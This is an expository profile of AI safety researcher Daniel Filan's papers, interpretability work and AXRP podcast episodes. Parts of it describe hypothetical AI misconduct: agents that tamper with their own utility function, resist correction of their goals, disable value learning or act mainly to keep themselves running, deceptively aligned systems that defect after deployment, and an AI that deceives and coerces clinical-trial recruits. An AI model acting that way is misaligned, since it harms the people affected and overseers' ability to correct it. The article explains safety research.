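# Daniel Filan: his career in AI safety research and podcasting

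## The Australian National University: speed priors and self-modifying agents

Daniel Filan is an AI safety researcher and the host of AXRP, the AI X-risk Research Podcast. He did his undergraduate honours work under Marcus Hutter at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra, and published two theory papers with Hutter's group in 2016. He then began a PhD in computer science at UC Berkeley under Stuart Russell, launched AXRP in December 2020 while still a student, and finished the PhD in 2024. He now works on risk assessment at METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities and assesses risks from the most advanced models. Before that he was a Senior Research Manager at MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors.

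Two ideas lie behind most of this work. AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Filan, in *Survey, store closing, Patreon*, an AXRP announcement, describes an existential risk, or x-risk, as a risk of "permanently and drastically curtailing humanity's future potential". Extinction is the clearest example, but a collapse with no recovery would also count. The philosopher Hilary Greaves surveyed the candidate definitions in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) and found it "not completely clear what this notion amounts to". One unsettled question is whether to count lost potential or lost expected value. If a very good future remains possible but becomes very unlikely, expected value falls a long way, but potential, read literally, does not.

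Alignment matters for existential risk because a highly capable system with the wrong goal could do damage that nobody can undo. In his dissertation, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, Filan (2024) describes an extreme case in which an agent performs well throughout training, then turns to a goal contrary to human intent once it is in use.

In the dissertation's acknowledgments, Filan credits Buck Shlegeris, who also went on to work in AI safety, with introducing him to the idea of existential risk from AI and to LessWrong, an internet forum whose users write about reasoning and the dangers of advanced AI. He thanks Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), for "voluminous writings on the subject". He also thanks LessWrong's developers from 2011 onwards, which suggests he began reading the forum around then. He writes that he would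 not have become interested in this direction of research without that community's discussions.

Marcus Hutter was Filan's honours advisor and the first person to advise him on an AI research project. On his website, Hutter describes his field, universal artificial intelligence, as a mathematical, top-down approach to AI. Researchers first work out what an ideal predictor or agent would do with unlimited computing power, then what a real computer could manage. This approach suits questions about machines nobody has built yet. Each of Filan's two papers from this period traces back to a workshop connected with MIRI.

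### Speed priors

The first paper is about the theory of sequence prediction. A source emits symbols one at a time, say 0s and 1s, according to a probability distribution μ, and a predictor that does not know μ has to guess each symbol before it appears. If μ is on the predictor's list of candidate distributions, a standard Bayesian method does well. It gives each candidate a weight, predicts with the weighted mixture, and raises the weights of the candidates that predicted best. Ray Solomonoff's 1960s theory covers the case where the predictor knows only that μ is computable.

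Solomonoff's answer was a single distribution over strings, now known as the Solomonoff prior, M. It is defined using a universal computer, one that can run any program, with coin flips as its program. M(x) is the probability that the computer's output starts with the string x. A program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^−ℓ, so M(x) is the sum of 2^−ℓ over all the programs whose output starts with x. A 10-bit program adds 1/1,024 and an 11-bit program half as much, so simple explanations of the data dominate. Comparing M(x0) with M(x1) shows whether 0 or 1 is more likely to follow x.

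Nobody can compute M exactly. The sum depends on which programs will ever print x, and a program that has run for a billion steps without output may print x on the next step or run forever. A proof by contradiction also shows that M is uncomputable. If a computer could calculate M, it could generate a sequence whose next symbol is always the one with the lower probability under M. That sequence would be computable, so a predictor using M should learn it, but the predictor would get every symbol wrong.

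Filan, Leike and Hutter (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, studied priors that avoid this problem by taking into account a program's running time as well as its length. Jan Leike, later a guest on AXRP, was then finishing a PhD under Hutter (Leike, 2016). Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed the basic idea in 2002, and Filan learned of it at a MIRI-funded workshop. The field still lacked a general guarantee of how well such a prior predicts and any bound on how long it takes to compute.

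The three authors' own variant, S_Kt, divides each program's weight by its running time t. It sums 2^−ℓ/t instead of 2^−ℓ over the same programs as before, so one more bit of length lowers the weight as much as doubling the running time. Schmidhuber's original, S_Fast, comes from a search that proceeds in phases. Phase i runs every program of up to i bits, giving a program of ℓ bits 2^(i−ℓ) steps, and each program that prints x adds 2^−i × 2^−ℓ to S_Fast(x). A program first succeeds around phase ℓ + log₂ t, where the factor 2^−i is already about 2^−ℓ/t, and the factor 2^−ℓ then penalizes length a second time. Filan and colleagues showed that S_Fast(x) equals the sum of 2^−2ℓ/t, up to a constant factor.

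To see why the doubled length matters, suppose two programs print the same string. Program A has 10 bits and takes 2^20 steps, about a million, while program B has 20 bits and takes 2^4 steps, or 16.

| Prior | Weight of a program | Program A | Program B | Heavier program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 2^−ℓ | 2^−10 | 2^−20 | A, by 1,024 to 1 |
| S_Kt | 2^−ℓ/t | 2^−30 | 2^−24 | B, by 64 to 1 |
| S_Fast | 2^−2ℓ/t | 2^−40 | 2^−44 | A, by 16 to 1 |

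So Schmidhuber's speed prior gives the slow program more weight here. It penalises slowness (without the division by t, A's lead would be about a million to one), but not enough to offset B's ten extra bits. S_Kt still counts as a speed prior because it shares two properties with the original. The strings that no program can print within t steps have a total probability of at most 1/t, and as a sequence gets longer, programs much slower than the fastest ones stop contributing to its probability.

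The main theorem compares a predictor that uses S_Kt with an ideal predictor that knows μ. Each guess incurs a loss between 0 and 1, and L stands for the ideal predictor's expected total loss over n symbols. The theorem requires that a computer can estimate μ in polynomial time: it can find μ(x) to within a constant factor, in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of x. The S_Kt predictor's expected loss then exceeds L by at most

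2D_n + 2√(L × D_n), where D_n = O(log n),

which means that D_n grows no faster than a constant times the logarithm of n. L cannot be larger than n, so the extra loss is at worst of the order of √(n log n), and the extra loss per symbol shrinks towards zero as the sequence goes on. The bound is much tighter for a deterministic sequence, where a fixed rule settles every symbol. There the ideal predictor makes no mistakes, L is zero, and only 2D_n is left. Between a thousand symbols and a million, a logarithmic bound of this kind merely doubles. The constant depends on the source, though, so no single error count holds for every sequence.

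D_n is the average of the logarithm of μ(x)/S_Kt(x), a ratio that measures how much less weight S_Kt gives to the data than the true distribution does. Filan and colleagues construct a decoder that reads random bits and prints each string x with probability of about μ(x). The shortest input that makes it print x has about −log₂ μ(x) bits, and for that input the decoder runs in polynomial time on average. The ratio is therefore at most something like a polynomial in n, and the logarithm of a polynomial is O(log n).

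This argument fails for S_Fast because the doubled length turns μ(x) into μ(x)². D_n gains an extra term, the entropy of the sequence, which for fair coin flips grows by one bit with every symbol. A bound that grows in proportion to n is worthless, since no predictor can lose more than n. Deterministic sequences have zero entropy, so on those S_Fast has the same logarithmic guarantee as S_Kt. Filan and his co-authors left open whether S_Fast also predicts random sources well, but they suspected that the S_Kt result does not carry over.

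The paper's method computes S_Fast faster than S_Kt. It can approximate either prior as closely as desired, but in general it takes exponential time for S_Fast and doubly exponential time for S_Kt. The difference comes from long programs. After k phases of Schmidhuber's search, the remaining contributions total at most 2^−k for S_Fast, while the matching bound for S_Kt is 2/(k+1). The S_Kt bound shrinks so slowly that the algorithm needs exponentially many phases, each more than twice as long as the one before. If some program generates the sequence in polynomial time, the computing time falls to polynomial for S_Fast and exponential for S_Kt.

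No algorithm can compute either prior in polynomial time on every string, because it could also be used to quickly generate a sequence that the prior predicts badly. M can't be computed at all for the same reason. Vladimir Vovk's 1989 method runs in polynomial time, but its user has to decide in advance how complex a source it will handle. S_Kt doesn't require that choice, but it is too slow to be practical.

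The paper appeared in May 2016 at AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics. It is about prediction theory and contains no argument about AI safety, but alignment researchers later found a use for the speed prior. A system that only pretends to share its designers' goals may need extra computation to keep up the pretence, so a training method that penalises computation might make such systems less likely. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, a post on LessWrong, presents the speed prior as a potential technique against this kind of deception, and a commenter complained that the post left out where the prior came from. The 2016 theorems do not establish whether the technique would work, because they concern ideal sums over all programs, and training a neural network is a very different process.

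### Self-modifying agents

Unlike a predictor, an agent acts, and some of its actions may affect the agent itself. Textbook models leave this out. In them, the agent acts on an environment and receives observations from it, but cannot change its own workings. A real machine is part of the world it acts on and might find a way to change its own code. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) asked which agents would have a reason to do so. Tom Everitt was the lead author, and Mayank Daswani and Hutter were the other co-authors. The work grew out of a MIRIx workshop, one of the local meetings that MIRI supported (MIRI, 2016).

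Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system will tend to preserve its goals, because they are more likely to be achieved if later versions of the system still pursue them. Everitt and his co-authors wanted to know exactly when that argument holds.

Their agent has a policy, which picks an action given everything that has happened so far, and a utility function, which scores each moment between 0 and 1. A discount factor γ, below 1, makes later moments count for less. The model adds a second part to every action. With policy modification, the agent chooses a move in the world together with the policy it will follow from the next step on. With utility modification, it chooses its next utility function, which determines its later behaviour. The agent can make any such change at any time. No real system has that much freedom, but an agent that keeps its goals under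 these conditions should also keep them when it has fewer options.

The paper's example is a generally intelligent agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface and scores itself by the reward it receives for legal moves and wins. Because of a bug in the interface, the agent can type a certain command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it does so depends on its value function, the formula it uses to rank courses of action.

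A hedonistic agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have then. After the switch, every position scores 1, and the discounted total reaches its maximum of 1/(1−γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9. No way of playing chess can beat that, so switching is optimal. Everitt and colleagues prove the same for hedonistic agents in general. They think that in the worst case, such an agent would act only to keep itself running and people would find it hard to stop.

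An ignorant agent evaluates the future with its current utility function, but predicts the future as if its current policy will keep choosing its actions, however it modifies itself. It therefore assigns the same value to two actions that differ only in the self-modification. The chess agent is indifferent to typing the command, so it could ruin itself by accident. Designers who treat the agent and the world as separate will typically build this kind of agent.

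A realistic agent also scores the future with its present utility function, but it predicts its later moves from the policy it will actually have. It therefore rejects the switch, because afterwards it would rate any move as perfect and play worse chess, which is a worse outcome by its present utility function. By a general theorem, if a realistic agent's initial policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts also acts optimally by the original utility function.

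If a new policy would act badly after some possible observation, its expected score is strictly lower than the old policy's, because the agent assigns every possible observation a probability above zero. An optimal agent therefore does not choose the new policy, and the same reasoning applies at each later step. Bill Hibbard had shown in 2012 that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. The 2016 theorem covers all optimal policies, which is more useful for safety, where the aim is to rule out bad outcomes and not just to show that a good one exists. Harmless changes remain possible, such as a rewrite that speeds up the agent's code without changing its behaviour.

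The paper won the Kurzweil Prize for Best AGI Paper at AGI 2016, a conference on artificial general intelligence, according to Hutter's own bibliography, *BibTeX of Marcus Hutter*. The conference took place in New York from 16 to 19 July (dblp, *AGI 2016*).

Part of the result is true by definition. The realistic value function is expected utility by the original standard, and Everitt and his co-authors call it "nearly tautological" that agents that maximise it do well by that standard. The comparison with two other definitions of expected utility is more informative. A designer could easily use either by mistake, and one leads to an agent that throws its goal away, while the other leads to an agent that may wreck itself.

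Goal preservation helps alignment only if the agent's utility function is a good one. If the designers try to correct a mistake in a realistic agent's utility function, the agent will resist. If they meant the function to change as the agent learned more about what people value, the agent has a reason to turn the learning off, since a later utility function would lead it to act in ways that score worse by its current one. It may also stop exploring, because trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers expected utility. The theorem also doesn't stop the chess agent from tampering with the chess program so that it reports wins, because that changes the agent's observations, not its utility function. Everitt and Hutter took up that problem in a companion paper.

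The guarantee also assumes a perfectly rational agent, one that knows what every self-modification would do and always finds the best option. Everitt and his co-authors defend this assumption as the limit that increasingly intelligent systems approach, but they name an agent that must learn the consequences of self-modification as an important next step. In 2020 Jakub Tětek and co-authors studied self-modification by agents with bounded rationality. The original proof rules out a worse policy because its expected score is lower, but an agent whose estimates are off by more than the difference could adopt it anyway. The agent would then use that worse policy to make its next choice, including the choice of a successor policy, and the theorem doesn't limit how much worse the policies could become.

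## Doctoral research at UC Berkeley: looking for structure inside neural networks

Filan started his PhD at Berkeley around the autumn of 2016. The date is an inference from *Spotlights*, an undated page by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) that describes him as a second-year student under Stuart Russell and mentions a colleague's internship in the summer of 2017. Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, launched CHAI in 2016, mainly with a grant of about $5.6 million from the Open Philanthropy Project, according to *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Conn, 2016). CHAI (2022) says it aims to turn AI research towards "provably beneficial systems" that people can still control as those systems approach or exceed human decision-making.

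Filan's early projects were mostly about inferring people's preferences from their actions. With Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and John Salvatier, he wrote *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, which CBMM's *Probabilistic Models of Cognition* describes as an interactive web book that describes and implements models of rational agents. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) dealt with people who plan in multi-step routines. Someone crossing a city might choose between walking and taking a taxi without ever thinking of borrowing a friend's bicycle. A program that assumes careful planning at every step could infer that this person enjoys sitting in taxis. Cundy and Filan's model also allows for routines. They tested whether it could distinguish a player's target from a random alternative in Wikispeedia, a game in which players click from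 one Wikipedia article to another. Accuracy rose from 62% to 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. The method does not scale well, because the number of possible routines grows exponentially. CHAI (2018) reports that Filan taught this kind of inference to about 30 students at the Human-Aligned AI Summer School that August.

### Why look inside a network

By then he had begun to move towards interpretability, research that tries to work out what a trained neural network computes inside. An early sign is a June 2018 notice from CHAI, *Daniel Filan Posts on Mechanistic Transparency for Machine Learning*. In *An analytic perspective on AI alignment*, Filan explains that most approaches to alignment start from a blueprint for an aligned system. He had no blueprint and no favourite approach. He wanted people to understand the systems that developers build anyway, and hoped this understanding would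 act as a "filter" that keeps dangerous ones out of use. An incomplete filter could still be useful. It might label systems "safe", "dangerous" or "don't know", and its value would depend on how often it had to use "don't know". The obvious difficulty is size, because a powerful network written out as pseudocode might have too many interacting pieces for any team to follow.

In the dissertation, Filan gives a more specific reason, goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system competently pursues the wrong goal in situations unlike its training. For example, an agent trained to reach an object that is always in the same place may learn to go to that place instead, and it will score just as well until someone moves the object. Di Langosco and colleagues ran this kind of experiment in 2022, and their agents went to the usual place. More testing with the object there would never have exposed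 the mistake. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about networks in general. Two networks can do equally well on the training data but compute their answers differently and then generalize differently, so standard testing cannot give enough assurance of safety.

A researcher trying to understand what a network computes needs some idea of what to look for. Filan takes two possibilities from a 2016 textbook on deep learning. The first is that each layer picks out features a person would recognise, such as edges, then corners, then parts of objects. The second is that the network is a program with many steps, and some of its activity is bookkeeping, like a counter in ordinary code. Filan leans towards the program view. Programmers cope with large programs by splitting them into modules that they can understand one at a time, so he looked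 for modules in networks. A useful module has to be fairly separate from the rest of the network and do a recognisable job.

### Clusters in the weights

Stephen Casper, Shlomi Hod, Cody Wild, Andrew Critch and Russell worked with Filan on the question of separation. Early conversations with Critch, Paul Christiano and Chris Olah also helped shape the research. A first version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular*, appeared in 2020, and a fuller version followed in March 2021, a few months after Filan launched AXRP.

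In that fuller version, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, turn the network into a graph. Each neuron is a point, each connection is a line, and the strength of the line is the size of the connection's weight, ignoring its sign. An algorithm called spectral clustering then sorts the points into 12 groups. It looks for a grouping with a low normalised cut, or n-cut:

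n-cut(X₁, …, X_k) = W(X₁, rest)/vol(X₁) + … + W(X_k, rest)/vol(X_k)

Here W(X₁, rest) is the total strength of the lines that run from group X₁ to points outside it. vol(X₁) is the total strength of the lines at each point in the group, added up over all its points, so a line inside the group counts twice, once for each end. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), a later related paper, adds a factor of ½, which only halves every score. Finding the lowest n-cut is computationally intractable for large graphs, so the algorithm solves an easier approximation.

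In a small example, neurons A and B are in one layer and C and D are in the next. The connections A–C and B–D have strength 0.9, while A–D and B–C have strength 0.1. If A is grouped with C and B with D, each group has a volume of 2, and the connections between the groups have a total strength of 0.2. The n-cut is 0.2/2 + 0.2/2 = 0.2. If A is grouped with D and B with C, the n-cut is 1.8/2 + 1.8/2 = 1.8.

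A low score might come only from the mix of weights, since a network with a few large weights and many tiny ones can be easy to divide however they are arranged. The researchers therefore compared each trained network with 50 copies whose weights they had randomly shuffled within each layer. In the example, a shuffle could give A both strong lines and B both weak ones. The best split into two groups would then score about 1.05, so the original 0.2 is largely due to the arrangement.

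They trained fully connected networks and small convolutional networks, which scan an image with filters, on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They also trained VGG, a larger convolutional network, on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. Some runs used dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, and some used pruning, which here removed 90% of the weights. The table gives the dissertation's averages over five networks for each condition. A network passes if its n-cut is lower than that of every one of the 50 shuffles.

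| Network and data | Training | N-cut, trained | N-cut, shuffled | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | Neither | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | Dropout | 9.97 | 10.30 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | Pruning | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | Both | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | Neither | 10.69 | 10.67 | 0 of 5 |
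| Small convolutional, MNIST | Both | 10.27 | 10.07 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Neither | 8.19 | 3.82 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Dropout | 8.84 | 8.28 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Pruning | 8.13 | 3.60 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Both | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |

The simplest networks were reliably clusterable, but the VGG networks needed both dropout and pruning. Even the fully connected networks failed when the researchers added an L1 penalty, which pushes weights towards zero. After pruning, the L1-penalized networks scored 10.06 on MNIST, while shuffled versions of them scored 2.72. Changing the number of groups between 4 and 12 made little difference, but no network passed with only two groups.

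The researchers also tested six networks that others had trained on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. Each had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of its 100 shuffles, but the difference was sometimes tiny. ResNet-50 scored 4.125, while its shuffles averaged 4.185, which is a statistically clear difference but a barely visible one in structure.

Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives the average share of a group's connection strength that leads out of the group. For the fully connected networks with dropout and pruning, that share is about 70%, compared with 77% after shuffling. Training therefore makes the networks more modular, but on average most of a group's connection strength still leads elsewhere, so a programmer would not call these groups modules.

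Learning itself seems to be part of what makes the networks clusterable. When the researchers trained networks on 60,000 images of random noise with random labels, the networks learned nothing and became no more clusterable than their shuffled versions. With only 3,000 such images and no dropout, all ten networks memorised the labels and passed the clusterability test. Filan and his co-authors also expected a network trained on a mixture of digits and simple line patterns to devote separate regions to each, and so to have a lower n-cut than a network trained on either alone. Instead, its n-cut was 7.96, between 8.88 for digits and 7.36 for lines.

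To build clusters in from the start, the researchers randomly assigned neurons to ten groups before training, then strengthened the connections within groups and weakened those between them. After pruning, fully connected networks initialized this way had a clustering score of 5.75 on MNIST instead of 8.88 (lower means more clustered), with essentially no loss of accuracy. The method had much less effect on convolutional networks.

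### What the clusters do

A cluster of neurons found in the weights is useful for interpretability only if the neurons also work together. Filan studied this with Casper, Hod, Wild and Critch, using importance and coherence as measurable proxies. A group of neurons is important if the network performs worse without it, and coherent if its neurons respond to the same features of the input. The researchers split each cluster by layer and compared each group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

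For the lesion test, they set all the weights into and out of a group to zero and measured how much accuracy the network lost. They also checked whether the loss was mainly in some classes of image, as it should be if the group specialised in, say, recognising the digit 7. For the feature-visualisation test, they used an optimiser to construct an image that activated the whole group as strongly as possible. A strong response suggests that the neurons respond to related features. If the network also confidently assigned that image to one class, the group was probably tied to that class.

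The researchers ran each test on five kinds of network and clustered each network in four ways, giving 20 combinations. The clustering used either the weights or the correlations between neurons' activity, either across the whole network or layer by layer. A combination passed if its groups beat random ones more often than chance would explain, after a correction for the number of tests.

| Property | Measurement | Combinations that passed |
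|---|---|---|
| Importance | Accuracy lost without the group | 19 of 20 |
| Coherence, input features | Response to the constructed image | 15 of 20 |
| Coherence, class | Uneven loss of accuracy across classes | 2 of 20 |
| Coherence, class | Confident answer to the constructed image | 4 of 20 |

The small convolutional networks failed on all three measurements of coherence, regardless of how the researchers clustered them. Clustering found unusually many very important groups, but the average group was clearly more important than a random one in only 5 of the 20 combinations. In the VGG networks on CIFAR-10, the typical group was less important than a random one.

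Filan argues that clustering does more than collect near-duplicate neurons, which would naturally respond to the same image. Grouping neurons by correlated activity should find duplicates more easily than grouping them by weights, yet it did not do reliably better. Dropout encourages duplication, but networks trained without it still had important and coherent groups in many cases.

This is reasonable evidence that the clusters have some function, but it falls well short of showing that a person can understand them. The tests can show that removing a cluster reduces accuracy, or that one image activates the whole cluster, but not what the cluster computes. They also don't show how clusters pass information to one another, which anyone reading the network as a program would need to know. The dissertation presents the method as a way to screen for clusters that deserve a closer look, and leaves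 finding out what they do as the most obvious next step. Until somebody does that, clusters can't serve the original purpose of predicting what a network will do in a new situation.

### A reward model for CoinRun

If groups of neurons don't specialise in particular classes, networks may not represent the features people would expect them to use. Filan examined this with Pavel Czempin and Adam Gleave, who later co-founded FAR.AI. They used CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps towards a coin, earning a reward of 10 for reaching it and 0 for everything else. They trained networks on about 900,000 examples to predict the reward from two consecutive frames.

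The networks did well by the usual standard. Always guessing the average reward gives a mean squared error of 0.92 on this data. One network, trained for 15 passes through the data, reached an error of 0.046 on held-out examples, and another, trained for 40 passes, reached 0.038.

The researchers then tried inputs unlike the training data. Some were random pixels, which contain no character or coin, so the right answer is 0. The researchers also hand-edited 16 real winning moments, for which the right answer is still 10. In some, they moved the character and coin to the left, and in others they put the coin overhead so that the character jumped up to it.

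| Input | Right answer | 15-pass network | 40-pass network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited winning moments | 10 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| Character and coin moved left | 10 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Coin placed overhead | 10 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| Noise, two different frames | 0 | 7.3 | 40.1 |
| Noise, same frame twice | 0 | 9.9 | 70.5 |

The network with the lower test error did far worse on noise, where it predicted up to seven times the largest reward in the game. Low test error therefore did not rule out this failure. An agent that used such a network to judge its own success, and could fill its view with static, might well prefer the static to the coin. Filan calls the result a novel example of goal misgeneralization, but that depends on the hypothetical agent, because the networks only predicted rewards and nothing in the experiment pursued a goal.

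Two standard tools gave only partial explanations. The researchers first used an optimiser to construct frames that maximised the predicted reward. These frames had predicted rewards of roughly 200 to 1,200 and showed high-contrast shapes that stayed in place but changed from pink to cyan between frames. Plain pink followed by plain cyan did not score highly, and scrambling the pixels lowered the prediction to between 2 and 18. The high predictions therefore depended on more than the colour change or the overall mix of colours, but the tests did not show what else mattered.

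The other tool was the linear probe, a simple formula fitted to the activity in one layer to see whether it contains a given quantity. The researchers probed for the distance between the character and the coin. Guessing the average distance gave a squared error of 17.2. In the 15-pass network, the best probe reduced this to 11.4, at a middle layer. At the last hidden layer the error was 17.1, almost as bad as guessing. When the researchers used only frames with the coin in view, the best probe roughly halved the error, but the last layer still contained almost nothing that a probe could use.

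A network might store distance in a form that the probes missed. To check, the researchers trained new networks on pictures of coloured dots, where the answer was the average distance between dots of the same colour. Representing distances should help with this task, yet probes again only halved the error. The dot networks were not very accurate, so the check leaves some doubt about how much to infer from a weak probe result.

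The researchers trained another network to give its own high-scoring constructed images a reward of 0. This network stopped rewarding noise almost entirely, but it still predicted a reward of only 0.03 when the coin was overhead.

Neither tool can show how a network gets from pixels to a prediction. A constructed image shows what increases the output, and a probe shows what information is present in a layer, whether or not the network uses it. Filan concludes that both tools rest on an assumption that is probably wrong, namely that networks represent understandable features as directions in their activity. This conclusion is stronger than the CoinRun results support, because a network that had learned an understandable but mistaken feature, such as "the character is dropping onto the coin", would also fail when the coin was overhead. The experiments do show that these networks were not measuring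 distance and using it properly.

### Later work on taking networks apart

These results are now mainly of historical interest. The clustering experiments used image classifiers with designs from the mid-2010s, and Filan had not extended the method to transformers, the design behind large language models. He was unsure how to turn a transformer's attention layers, which combine information from different words, into a graph. He also doubted that single neurons were the right points to put in the graph. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues had found combinations of neurons that seemed easier to interpret than single neurons. If those combinations are the real units, sorting neurons into groups could split them up.

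Naseem (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, still calls language models' decision-making "largely opaque". One method Naseem surveys is circuit discovery, in which researchers look for the parts of a network that carry out a particular task. Because they choose the task first, they already know one thing a circuit does when they find it. Filan's weight-based clustering needed no task or data, which made it easy to automate, but it didn't show what the groups did.

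Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that alignment depends on understanding how structure in the training data produces structure in the network. Filan and his co-authors encountered this problem when their mixture of digits and lines did not produce the clusters they expected. Without a theory of how data shapes a network's structure, researchers would have to search each new network for its parts from scratch and could not predict how changing the training data would alter those parts.

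## AXRP and The Filan Cabinet: how the podcasts work and what Filan argues

Filan launched AXRP in December 2020, during his doctoral work on clusters. In his launch post, *Announcing AXRP the AI X-risk Research Podcast* (2020), he says he will interview researchers about a paper they have written, covering "the ideas in the paper and why they matter". He adds in *About*, on the show's website, that he hopes listeners will get a sense of how the work might reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI. In *Announcing The Filan Cabinet* (2022), he writes that he tries to draw out researchers' underlying views, including which lines of research they find promising.

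Most episodes are a long conversation with one guest, and Filan publishes full transcripts. By June 2026 *AXRP* had roughly 100 hours of audio, with a median episode length of 1 hour 47 minutes, according to its Play Podcasts page. Filan often restates a guest's idea in his own words and asks whether he has it right before raising a doubt, which helps listeners who have not read the paper.

Finan Adamson edited the show for its first year or so, followed by Jack Garrett until October 2024 and then Kate Brunotts. Amber Dawn Ace has helped with transcription since August 2022. An early grant of $5,280 paid for editing, transcription and recording space, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021). At the time, each episode was getting 200 to 400 downloads. Asya Bergal, who wrote up the grant, argued that informal conversation can reveal researchers' motives and their confidence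 in their results better than published work does. By 2024 Filan was also thanking Lightspeed Grants for funding and listeners for donations.

### From technical papers to law and forecasting

In June 2026, the episode list on Filan's site contained 58 interviews and four announcements, ending with episode 49 from February 2026. The numbering is irregular, with an episode 7.5 and nine short interviews numbered 38.0 to 38.8 instead of an episode 38. The 59th interview, episode 50, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, came out on 3 August 2026 and was still the newest in early September.

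The early episodes were mostly technical, on subjects such as how to stop an AI system from causing unwanted side effects. Forecasting also appeared in the first year, but law and policy came later. Elizabeth Seger discussed AI governance in episode 26, which GreaterWrong's *AXRP* dates to November 2023, and a law professor followed five months later. In episode 44, *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), another law professor discussed giving AI systems rights as a way to protect people. Filan's show notes for *AXRP* summarise Guive Assadi's related argument in episode 48 that AI systems that owned property would come to depend on the property system, and so would have a reason not to undermine it by killing or robbing humans. Episode 46 was about small groups using AI to seize a country. The technical episodes also continued, and episode 49 was about game theory between programs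 that can read each other's source code.

The Lifland interview shows how Filan handles a forecast. *AI 2027* is a detailed scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and become superintelligent within about a year. Filan asked which parts its authors believed. Lifland said they had tried to make the main developments likely, but many details were individually unlikely. They gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals they assigned to the AI systems. Filan also asked why the scenario has two endings if its authors thought the one in which nearly everyone dies was more likely. Lifland answered that they wanted to show what success might look like. They had tried to write a good ending that didn't depend on solving alignment in a few months, but could not make the politics realistic.

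### Suing AI developers: the interview with Gabriel Weil

Episode 28, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, came out in April 2024. Weil, an assistant professor at Touro Law, had worked mainly on climate policy. He wants to change tort law, which lets people sue for harms other than broken contracts. He is concerned that AI developers keep the profits from a risky system while outsiders bear much of the risk. A one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world may be worth taking for a company with a 50% chance of making $100 billion, but not for everyone else. A company that had to pay for the harm it risked would take more care.

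Filan pointed out that nobody can sue after the world has ended. Weil's solution is to collect the money earlier, when a system causes a smaller harm that could have been much worse. The court would add punitive damages, a sum on top of the victims' compensation, to cover the disaster that the company risked. In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them, and perhaps a few hundred suffer ill effects. They sue for their injuries, and the company also pays punitive damages because it could not have been confident that the system would fail in such a limited way.

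The extra sum is the expected cost of harms too large for anyone to collect damages for. Weil imagined a system with one chance in 10,000 of causing a million deaths and one chance in a million of wiping out humanity. Filan mentioned that US agencies value a life at about $10 million, which puts the expected cost of the first risk at $1 billion and the second at $80 billion, counting only the eight billion people now alive. Weil would spread the total over the cases that courts can handle. He would add more in cases where preventing the actual harm would also have made a catastrophe less likely, so that companies gain most by fixing the underlying problem.

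Filan doubted that juries could work out such numbers. Weil replied that they would hear experts from both sides and needn't be accurate, as long as they didn't lean consistently in one direction, because companies respond to the bill they expect. Filan then asked whether a cruder but more predictable formula might be better. The economist Robin Hanson had proposed one in *Foom Liability* (2023):

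D = (M + H) × F^N

Here D is the total damages, H is the harm to the victims, and M and F are constants that lawmakers would choose. N is the number of warning signs, out of eight, that contributed to the harm, such as intentional deception or the system fighting its owners for control. If M and H are both $10 million and F is 3, the company would owe $1.6 billion for four signs and $131 billion for all eight. Weil objected that many of the signs are matters of degree, so juries would still have a lot of discretion. He also saw no good reason to weight the signs equally. He would welcome a formula with inputs that are easier to estimate, but thought nobody had one yet.

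They also compared lawsuits with regulation. Weil said that neither governments nor the leading companies know how to make advanced AI safe, so he wants to leave the problem with the companies, which have most of the expertise. Filan added that courts rule after something has gone wrong, when people know more than they did when the rules were written. Weil would still allow regulation, as long as it didn't block lawsuits. A regulator could decide how much liability insurance a developer must buy, instead of whether to license its system.

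Filan next objected that the scheme assumes developers know the risks and neglect them because the harm would fall on other people. A developer who sincerely thinks the risk is tiny won't much fear being sued. Weil accepted this as a fair criticism of liability alone, but thought compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer has its own reasons to be cautious. Filan replied that insurers might not know what to avoid either. Weil answered that this is a bigger problem for regulators, who must know both how large the risk is and what to do about it. He conceded that no policy short of a ban would help if a deadly system looked safe on all the available evidence.

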